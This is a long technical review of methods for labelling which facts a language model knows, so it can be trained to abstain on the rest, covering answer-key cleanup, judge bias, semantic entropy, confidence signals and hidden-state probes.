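OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that were hard for models of the time. Haas and colleagues at Google cut it to 1,000. Most of the questions they removed were not faulty, but many repeated one another, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers attributed this repetition to poorly chosen incentives for the question writers. They also removed questions to balance the topics and to respect websites' restrictions on how their pages are used.

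After those steps, 1,218 questions remained. The researchers compared the keys with the cited sources and with answers from models that could search the web. They removed about one question in eight, 101 because they were ambiguous or had irreconcilable sources and 44 because their sources gave numbers more than 5 percent away from the key. Such questions were probably rarer in the original set, because the researchers had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models are likely to get a question wrong when its key is bad.

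They also corrected answer keys with dates that were too precise or not precise enough, and added acceptable ranges to many numerical keys. The original key for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and the grader had rejected an answer that was 46 visitors lower. Small counts still need an exact match, while medium-sized numbers get a margin of about 1 percent and very large ones about 5 percent. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

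To improve the grader's instructions, Haas and colleagues had it grade each answer ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. A builder can use the same method to choose which grades a person should check.

### Judges from the same family

Developers often use one of their own models as the judge. Meta, for example, had Llama 3 grade its own replies. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of a strong model's preference for its own answers is justified because those answers are better. When a judge does favour its own wrong answers, it is mainly on questions it handles badly, which are the ones where a builder most needs to detect errors. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem, and giving it the source passage, as Meta did, should help too.

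The risk of misjudging an answer is greatest when the judge model has no answer key and uses its own answer instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one large set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

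When the judge has an answer key, the evidence for favouritism is weaker. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little sign that judges favoured their own answers, and even less that they favoured answers from other models in their family. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the GPT-5.6 judge raised its own score by 2.0 points compared with human grading, and the scores of three other companies' models by 0.9 to 1.5 points, a difference too small to prove much. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found judges preferred models from their own family, though it warns that in simple comparisons a judge can look biased when the answers it prefers are in fact better. Using a judge from another family, as Aijaz and colleagues did, is an easy precaution.

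### The lucky guess

A perfect grader would still accept a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person and picks a birth month at random. Its chance of being right at least once in eight independent tries is

1 − (11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.50.

Gao and colleagues count a question as solvable if at least one of eight answers is correct. Under that rule, this model would count as knowing roughly half of all birth months. The table shows how often pure guessing passes each of three rules.

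| What the question asks for | At least one right in eight | At least two | More than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 99.6% | 96% | 36% |
| One of four options | 90% | 63% | 3% |
| Birth month | 50% | 14% | 0.02% |
| Birthday (day and month) | 2% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |

A stricter cut-off helps a lot if a model's guesses vary, but they often don't. A model that answers "June" whenever it is asked for an unfamiliar person's birth month will be right for about one person in twelve. For those people it will be right every time, so it will pass even a rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten.

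The builder has to change the question to catch that model. Asking for the full date of birth makes a correct guess very unlikely. If the question must be multiple choice, the builder can move the correct option around, as Calderon and colleagues did, so that each position is correct twice in eight tries. A model that always picks the first option then gets only two of the eight right.

Calderon and colleagues also discarded facts that a model could guess from the surrounding text. They asked about each remaining fact in both directions, with two wordings for each, and counted it as known only if the model got more than half of its eight answers right on each of the four questions. A birth month could never qualify, because the reverse question, "Who was born in June?", has millions of correct answers.

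Requiring a model to answer correctly in both directions would be too strict for abstention labels, since the reversal curse can make it fail in only one. But the reverse question can still help expose a guess. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk may guess Oasis because the band is famous, but that fame won't help it name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played.

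## Can the model's agreement with itself replace an answer key?

Nearly all the labelling methods described so far compare a model's answers with an answer key. Quiz collections such as TriviaQA include one, but most questions people ask a model have no key, and errors in a key produce errors in the labels. If a model's uncertainty predicted its errors well enough, a builder could collect questions from anywhere and train the model to abstain wherever it seemed unsure, without looking up any answers.

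### Three measures of uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The cheapest measure of uncertainty averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. If the answer to question *q* consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the average log-probability is

*s*(*q*) = (1/*m*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The average log-probability is (−0.11 − 0.92)/2 ≈ −0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6 per token. Dividing by *m* keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The builder needs only one answer per question, but the score also falls when the model is uncertain about phrasing. If the model splits its probability between "Oasis" and "It was Oasis", the score is lower, although both answers name the same band.

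A builder can instead sample several answers and count how many agree, but this method is also sensitive to phrasing. Zhang and colleagues calculated entropy by treating every different string as a different answer, so a model that replies "The capital of France is Paris" and then "Paris is France's capital" appears uncertain.

Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and puts them in one group if so. A list of four names that includes the right one implies the short answer, but the short answer doesn't imply the list, so the two go in separate groups. The semantic entropy, *SE*, is then the same sum that Zhang and colleagues used, −Σ *p* ln *p*, except that *p* is each group's share of the answers.

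Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question ten times and names The Stone Roses seven times, Happy Mondays twice and Oasis once. Then

*SE* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

For ten answers, the value ranges from 0 to ln 10 (about 2.30), which it reaches when all ten differ. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the result would still be 0.80 if the model had named Oasis seven times and The Stone Roses once.

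### Choosing abstention examples by semantic entropy

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used this measure to build training data for Llama 3 8B. For each question, they sampled one answer with almost no randomness and ten with more, then computed the semantic entropy of the ten. If the entropy was above a threshold, they set the training reply to "I don't know the answer." Otherwise they used the low-randomness answer, whether it was right or wrong.

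They judged the results by how far a model falls short of answering every question correctly. With *D* questions, *C* right answers and *I* wrong ones, their measure is

√((*I*² + (*D* − *C*)²) / (2*D*²)),

and lower is better. It is lenient towards wrong answers. A model that abstains on everything scores 0.71, and one that answers everything does better than that as long as it is right more than 29 percent of the time.

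The table gives average scores for three ways of choosing the abstentions. The semantic entropy column is for the version that used Llama 3 70B to group the answers.

| Test | Untrained model | One answer checked against the key | Entropy of strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
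| Full sentences, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

Semantic entropy came first in every row, ahead even of labels based on the answer key. Its margins over the untrained model are small for full sentences, and they disappeared when a smaller model did the grouping, with a score of 0.411 in the first row. The reduction in hallucination rates of up to 30.1 percent reported in the paper's introduction is actually a reduction in this combined measure, from 0.521 for the weakest competitor to 0.364.

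The comparison with the answer key also gives semantic entropy an advantage. Tjandra and colleagues trained models at nine disagreement thresholds and kept the one that scored best on held-out questions from the training dataset, while the key-based labels had no threshold to adjust. The first two rows report scores on the same questions used to choose the threshold, so the last two are the fairer test. Semantic entropy needs no answer key for the thousands of training questions, but a builder still needs one for a few hundred held-out questions to choose the threshold.

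### Comparing confidence with correctness labels

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried the signal that takes less computation, average log-probability, on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The signal scored 0.78, 0.82 and 0.86 on the three Llama models, rising with model size. On the three Qwen models it scored 0.76, 0.78 and 0.73, with the lowest score on the largest model.

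The researchers then ranked 700 training questions by confidence. They taught each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked questions and to repeat its own answers to the rest. For comparison, they trained the same models to abstain on the questions the models had answered wrongly according to the key. They adjusted the label-free version so that its coverage, the share of questions it answered, roughly matched the coverage of the version trained with the key. A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, graded the answers to 700 test questions about different people and things.

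| Model | Wrong answers, untrained | Trained with correctness labels | Trained with confidence | Coverage with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

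Wrong answers are reported as a share of the questions each model answered. On all six models, the confidence intervals for the two kinds of training overlap, so the study detected no difference between labels based on the model's agreement with itself and labels that require an answer key.

The study failed to find a difference, but it was poorly equipped to detect one. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 test questions after the label-free training, so its measured error rate of 28.6 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 40 percent. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, because Asaria and colleagues trained each version only once. To show that the methods are equivalent, they would have had to choose a difference small enough to ignore and rule out anything larger, which they name as the next step.

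The models trained with correctness labels also answered more questions, roughly 15 to 50 percent compared with 8 to 38 percent for the label-free models. A model that answers fewer questions can limit itself to easier ones, which would make the label-free method look better than it is. The correctness labels came from string-matching a single answer per question, so a builder who samples eight or ten answers and grades them well might beat both methods.

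Both methods also greatly reduce the number of right answers. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B got about 56 percent of the questions right when it answered all of them. After the label-free training, it got about 32 percent right. It avoided only about 1.6 wrong answers for each right answer it lost. The paper reports a ratio of about seven to one, presumably from a setting where the models abstain much less.

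The signal's main weakness is that it misses confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that on 36 percent of all items, the model gave a wrong answer too confidently for the signal to flag. This figure, too, must come from a more permissive setting than the table's, because wrong answers in the table make up at most about 7 percent of all questions. A stricter threshold excludes more confident errors, but it also excludes right answers with the same confidence. In the training data, errors above the threshold are worse than missed abstentions, because the recipe pairs those questions with the model's own answers and so trains the model to repeat its mistakes.

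### Certainty crossed with knowledge

A model is sometimes confidently wrong about a fact that it gives correctly when asked in another way. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts hallucinations by whether the model can otherwise give the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. The table lists the paper's names for the four combinations and what a confidence-based recipe would teach in each case.

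| | Model knows the fact | Model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of its wrong answer | "Certainty misalignment": teaches the wrong answer | "Uninformed guess": teaches the wrong answer |
| Uncertain of its wrong answer | "Hesitation": teaches abstention on a fact the model can recall | "Informed hedging": teaches abstention correctly |

Only the last of these labels is clearly right.

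To decide what each model knew, Simhi and colleagues showed it three worked examples and collected six answers to each question. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none was, and set aside the 3 to 5 percent of questions that fell in between. They then asked the known questions again with one worked example and a different lead-in. Some lead-ins were ordinary requests for help, some asked for accuracy, and one described two students who only needed to pass a test. The models now got 4 to 6 percent of the known TriviaQA facts wrong, and 7 to 14 percent of those from Natural Questions. Part of the loss may come from having one worked example instead of three.

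To check the sorting, the researchers shifted the models' internal activations towards the pattern typical of right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known facts but only 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown facts. The difference supports the split between the two groups, though most errors in both groups remained.

Simhi and colleagues then measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43 percent of the errors on known facts were above the threshold for certainty. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the share was 39.6 percent by token probability and 20.0 percent by semantic entropy.

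These figures are shares of the model's errors, and it made errors on only a small share of the facts it had learned. Multiplying the two rates suggests that Mistral gave wrong answers with high certainty, measured by token probability, on about 1 percent of the TriviaQA facts it had learned and about 4 percent of those from Natural Questions. *HACK* doesn't estimate how common confident errors are on facts the model hasn't learned, and those errors may matter more to a builder working with obscure questions.

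Simhi and colleagues found that a model's confident errors under two different lead-ins overlapped far more than random sets of its errors of the same size. For Llama on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 26 percent, compared with 5 percent for random sets. Training a model to follow instructions also seems to make its confidence less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, whereas about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had 0.9 or more. A threshold chosen on one version of a model may therefore be far too lenient for another.

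Simhi and colleagues scored methods for reducing hallucinations by the share of certain-but-wrong answers each one caught. The methods did much worse on these answers than on errors in general. Prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Methods that abstain when sampled answers vary or have low probability did somewhat better, but still far worse than on ordinary errors. Some of that drop follows from how the errors were selected, because a method that looks for uncertainty will struggle to catch errors the model makes with certainty. Classifiers trained on the model's activations did best, and adding examples of confident errors to their training raised their scores by a few points.

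### What agreement cannot show

Two copies of a model could be trained on the same text, except for a thousand pages about the Boardwalk that name Oasis in one copy's data and The Stone Roses in the other's. If both copies learned their answer equally well and gave it ten times out of ten with the same probability, both would have a semantic entropy of 0. No calculation based on confidence or agreement could distinguish the right copy from the wrong one, because its inputs would be the same for both.

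Agreement measures how stable an answer is. It works as a stand-in for correctness because models tend to repeat what they have learned and vary what they invent, and because most of what they have learned is true. How closely agreement matches correctness depends on the questions, so a builder has to check the match for each new set of questions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly self-agreement can fail. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times out of 16. They tested each signal on right answers mixed with self-consistent errors, and separately on right answers mixed with other errors. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to look more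 certain than right ones. This can happen because self-consistent errors are unanimous by definition, while some right answers vary. The definition doesn't require high token probability, but that signal's AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. The varied errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for agreement therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

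The researchers suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be the cause, but they didn't test this. One of their findings suggests this isn't the main cause. Among the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B also repeated that answer on only 9.6 percent, and a misconception common on the web should affect both models. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model probably answers more questions correctly. Still, the low overlap means a builder without an answer key can find some errors by comparing models from different companies. If both give stable answers that conflict, at least one is a confident error, provided the question has only one correct answer.

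Newer models show the same pattern. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. On 39 to 99 percent of the questions that drew hallucinations, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy was no better than chance on four of the seven datasets. Token probabilities recovered some of the lost information, but for 21 to 56 percent of these single-group hallucinations, token-level uncertainty was lower than for a typical correct answer.

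Coarse grouping probably exaggerates these figures. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, which can put two different dates or amounts in one group. On a set of financial summaries with easily confused names and numbers, a measure that used degrees of similarity instead of groups raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75, so some of the apparent agreement there was disagreement that the grouping had hidden.

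Builders can also try to make a model's answers less uniform. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that for about 12 percent of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one dataset, all ten sampled answers were identical. They trained models to express the same correct answer in many different ways. Afterwards, the answers also varied more in meaning, mainly on questions where the model was hallucinating. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.82 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.84 for Qwen 2.5 7B, though ordinary fine-tuning alone raised Qwen to 0.80. This training can expose a made-up answer that the model settled on too quickly, but it shouldn't be expected to expose a false claim that was repeated across many pages of the model's training data.

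### When the wording changes the answer

A model can also give inconsistent answers about a fact it knows. In one of Simhi and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly gives the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answers "Arctic fox" when the prompt begins with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. A builder who samples only with the second prompt might see the model consistently answer "Arctic fox", while one who pools answers from both prompts would see disagreement and teach the model to abstain on a fact it can recall.

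Disagreement can also be harmless when a question has several acceptable answers. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many people sit on the jury in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that knows this may vary its answers, and their entropy will then be high.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test for errors that depend on wording. They ask each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings, and check whether any reply is correct. If one is, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none is and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses "confabulations" for the hallucinations that semantic entropy does detect.) The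 labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases. Kim and colleagues also found that detectors gave their highest scores to replies in which the model had already expressed uncertainty. Some of the detectors' reported success therefore comes from replies that already warned the user.

The test can't replace an answer key, because someone has to recognise the right answer. Lucky guesses can also pass it, as they can under Gao and colleagues' rule of one right answer in eight. For the median semantic illusion, a Llama model answered only 13 percent of the paraphrases correctly, and a Gemma model answered 17 percent correctly.

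A builder who can look up only a few answers might start with two groups of questions. The first is questions that the model answers consistently for each wording but differently across wordings, since it may be able to recall some of those facts. The second is a random sample of questions where all the model's answers agree. If the model is wrong on 20 of 200 sampled questions, about a tenth of the answers that a label-free recipe would teach are confident errors.

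## Do a model's hidden states show what it knows?

Agreement and token probabilities both come from a model's output. A builder who has the weights can also record the model's internal activations as it processes a question. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that predicts from those activations whether the model will answer correctly. It needs only one pass over the question and no written answer, so it takes much less compute than sampling eight or ten replies. It might also detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the output.

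### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Probes often use the state at the last token of the question, because by then the model has processed the whole question and is about to generate the first word of its answer.

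Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple probe:

1. Give the model each question and record the hidden state at its last token.
2. Let the model answer, and grade the answer against the key.
3. Average the states for the questions it got right, and separately for those it got wrong.
4. Draw a line from the "wrong" average to the "right" one. A new question's score is how far along that line its state lies, measured from the midpoint.
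5. Compare layers on a separate set of questions and use the one that best separates right from wrong.

Many researchers use logistic regression instead of averages. It finds a list of weights **w** and a number *b* such that **w**·**x** + *b* tends to be positive when the model answers correctly and negative when it doesn't, where **x** is the hidden state. The boundary lies where the sum is zero, and a question's signed distance from it is

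*d* = (**w**·**x** + *b*) / ‖**w**‖.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with **w** = (3, 4) and *b* = −5. A question with the state (3, 4) would have *d* = (9 + 16 − 5)/5 = 4, well inside the "right" side. The state (1, 1) would have *d* = 0.4, barely on that side, and (0, 0) would have *d* = −1, on the other side.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. About 160 trivia questions were enough to train a fairly good probe, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. A probe trained on trivia also predicted which questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals a model would get right, but it failed on mathematical word problems. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being told to, mostly on questions with low probe scores.

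The researchers also trained a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model. On trivia, it predicted slightly better than the probe. A probe can therefore do well on familiar kinds of question by recognising which ones are hard. But when the kind of question changed, the probe beat every alternative, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities and by 10 to 22 on birth years.

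### Known facts and facts the model never produces

Aijaz and colleagues fitted probes to three of the models they had sampled eight times per question. For each model they took 5,000 facts, half in Arabic and half in English. Half of the 5,000 facts were known, and the model never got the other half right in eight attempts. The table shows how well each probe separated the known facts from the others.

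| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 16 of 32 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.923 | 33 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.890 | 39 of 60 |

Several controls tested whether the probe was picking up something trivial. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. Question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. Matching the two groups for length lowered the AUROC for Gemma 4 31B from 0.890 to 0.831, so length may account for a little of the probe's performance.

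They also tried a probe on the state before the first layer, which scored about 0.5. This control is weaker than it looks because the last token of the prompt belongs to the chat format and is the same for every question, so its state before the first layer has no information about the question. A classifier given only the question's text would have been a stricter test. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the score at later layers comes from the topic.

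The larger limitation is that the researchers left out weak facts, which are the hardest to label. They also used equal numbers of known and never-produced facts, whereas most facts in their collection are unknown. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 can classify about 84 percent of each group correctly. Among 1,000 facts, of which 100 are known and 900 never produced, such a probe would mark 228 as known, including 144 that the model never produces. It would also mark 16 of the 100 known facts as unknown, and training would teach the model to abstain on them.

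Aijaz and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe only as a first pass. The builder accepts its clearest "unknown" labels and samples at least four answers for each remaining fact. They estimate that this would cut the labelling time for Gemma 4 12B to about 3 machine-hours, less than half the time under their sampling-only budget. But the estimate assumes that only about 12 percent of the facts need sampling, and they haven't tested the procedure on a full collection.

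The time savings are also least certain for the models that take longest to sample. The two slowest models reason before answering, and Aijaz and colleagues fitted no probes to them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when gpt-oss-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe on its state before the answer reached an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 in the same test, so the state held some information that the linear probe couldn't extract.

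It isn't clear whether probes get better or worse as models grow. The scores in the table fall with size, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results from their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### What else could a probe be reading?

Some high published scores come from badly constructed tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on six question-answering datasets. Four of the datasets put a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt, and a comparison of the wording alone, with no access to the model, scored 0.98 on one of them. On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, two probes trained on labelled examples still reached about 0.91. Methods that needed no labels did little better than chance, so a builder who wants a probe will probably need an answer key to train it.

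On RAGTruth, the sixth set, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. That set tests whether a model's answer agrees with documents it was given, so we can infer little from this failure about the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

A probe can also score well while adding little to what the output already shows. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a predictor that already used the text of the question and answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, AUROC rose by only 0.002 and 0.004.

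The recall task left little room for improvement. An answer counted as wrong only if the identifier didn't exist, and for Qwen the text of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Still, a probe may not improve the labels much for a builder who already has sampled answers. Its clearest advantage is that it takes little compute.

### GeoDe: keep only the clearest quarter

An and colleagues use a probe to choose training examples instead of just to save time. They argue that the bad labels from sorting by correctness cluster in a "gray zone" near the probe's boundary, where the hidden states of right and wrong answers overlap. Their method, GeoDe (short for "geometric denoising"), removes that zone:

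1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and sort them by whether its answer was right.
2. Train a logistic regression probe on the hidden states from the last layer.
3. Compute the signed distance *d* for each of the remaining questions, about 77,600 in all.
4. Keep the 25 percent that lie farthest from the boundary on either side.
5. Where *d* is positive, use the answer key's answer as the training reply. Where it is negative, use "I don't know".
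6. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

One version reads the hidden state at the end of the question, and another reads it at the end of the model's answer.

The closest competitor is Probe-Tuning, which also labels questions by which side of the boundary they fall on but keeps those near it. An and colleagues take the idea from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which used models' internal signals to filter biographies for training. After training on the filtered text, 66.9 percent of Mistral 7B's claims were correct, compared with 54.9 percent when an external filter chose the text. But for Llama 2 7B, the internal filter rejected every claim.

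To score the trained models, An and colleagues call a question known if the untrained model's one answer was right. They compute one F1 score, *A*, for answering known questions correctly and another, *B*, for abstaining on the rest. The reliability score is 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*), which is high only when both are high. Each cell in the table gives this score for Llama 3 8B and then for Qwen3 8B.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
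|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, one answer | 74.4 / 75.0 | 58.7 / 58.7 | 63.5 / 59.3 | 25.4 / 21.0 |
| R-Tuning, ten answers | not run / 76.2 | not run / 60.0 | not run | not run |
| Probe-Tuning, question state | 75.7 / 73.3 | 62.5 / 59.4 | 64.5 / 58.5 | 22.6 / 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer state | 73.4 / 74.1 | 56.9 / 58.1 | 66.1 / 60.0 | 30.9 / 20.6 |
| GeoDe, question state | 77.1 / 77.6 | 64.0 / 61.6 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 30.7 / 21.7 |
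| GeoDe, answer state | 76.7 / 75.6 | 63.3 / 60.0 | 69.3 / 61.6 | 31.2 / 22.8 |

With the question state, GeoDe beats one-answer R-Tuning by 2.7 to 5.3 points for Llama. On Natural Questions, nearly all of the gain comes from answering known questions. The F1 score for answering them rises from 47.0 to 54.0, while the F1 score for abstention barely changes. For Qwen, the gains are 2.6 and 2.9 points on the first two tests but only 0.5 on SciQ and 0.7 on SimpleQA. For the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, GeoDe scores slightly lower than R-Tuning on Natural Questions (53.8 against 54.1).

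The ten-answer version of R-Tuning is the more interesting comparison because, like GeoDe, it discards doubtful questions, keeping only those for which all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong. An and colleagues ran it only on Qwen3 8B and describe it as inferior to GeoDe. It scores lower than GeoDe's question-state version, by 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions, but higher than the answer-state version on TriviaQA and the same on Natural Questions. Much of GeoDe's advantage therefore seems to come from dropping doubtful questions, which a builder can also do by sampling answers.

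GeoDe's results also depend on the choice to keep the farthest 25 percent of questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B scored 68.1 with the farthest 6.25 percent, 77.6 with 25 percent and 75.6 with 50 percent. At 50 percent, GeoDe's lead over R-Tuning would be only 0.6 points. These scores come from the same tests as the main comparison, so the 25 percent setting may suit those tests particularly well.

GeoDe's evidence for the gray zone is indirect. When questions were divided into ten groups by distance from the probe's boundary, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6, which is close to guessing. Training Qwen on the nearest quarter of questions gave a lower TriviaQA score than training on the farthest quarter, 73.2 against 77.6. But GeoDe takes its training labels from the probe, so training on the nearest questions would go badly even if sorting by correctness had labelled them well.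 The results show that a builder shouldn't trust the probe near its boundary, but not how many of the correctness labels in that region are wrong.

### Right answers that the model never gives

A probe can also judge a particular answer. *Inside-Out* uses this to ask whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

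*K* = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs).

An "external" score may use only the model's token probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model is asked to judge an answer. An "internal" score may use the model's hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher *K* than every external one.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. In relative terms, *K* was on average 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

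One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma nearly always answered "BMW". The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answers' probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, though it never appeared in 1,000 samples.

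On 9 percent of all the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 percent, for the model's ordinary answers, to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the sampled answers had always included the right one.

This is good evidence that the model holds some information about certain facts that would be labelled unknown in a sampling test. It's weaker evidence about what to put in the training set. The researchers had to supply the missing answers, and recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Gemma will still answer "BMW" when a user asks about the bus. The score also works better for ranking answers than for accepting or rejecting them. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a builder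 who accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

*Inside-Out* also casts doubt on Aijaz and colleagues' conclusion that their unknown facts are missing from the models. They base this conclusion partly on the probe's ability to separate those facts from known ones. But they trained the probe to predict whether a model produces a fact, so a fact that the model has stored but never produces would also be classed as unknown.

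### Recall or truth?

The main objection to using probes for labels is that they may detect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, its answer has little to do with her name. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is also wrong, but it is using a real association, since his name often appears with that city.

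To separate the two kinds, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. They then blocked each model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The cut-off is strict, because many right answers must also fall below that average, so some "unassociated" errors probably rest on weaker associations.

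They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe on the last token keeps some ability to detect associated errors, but far too little to label them reliably. Mistral's results were similar, at 0.92 and 0.63. In Llama's later layers, the states for associated errors overlap those for right answers, while the states for unassociated errors form a separate cluster.

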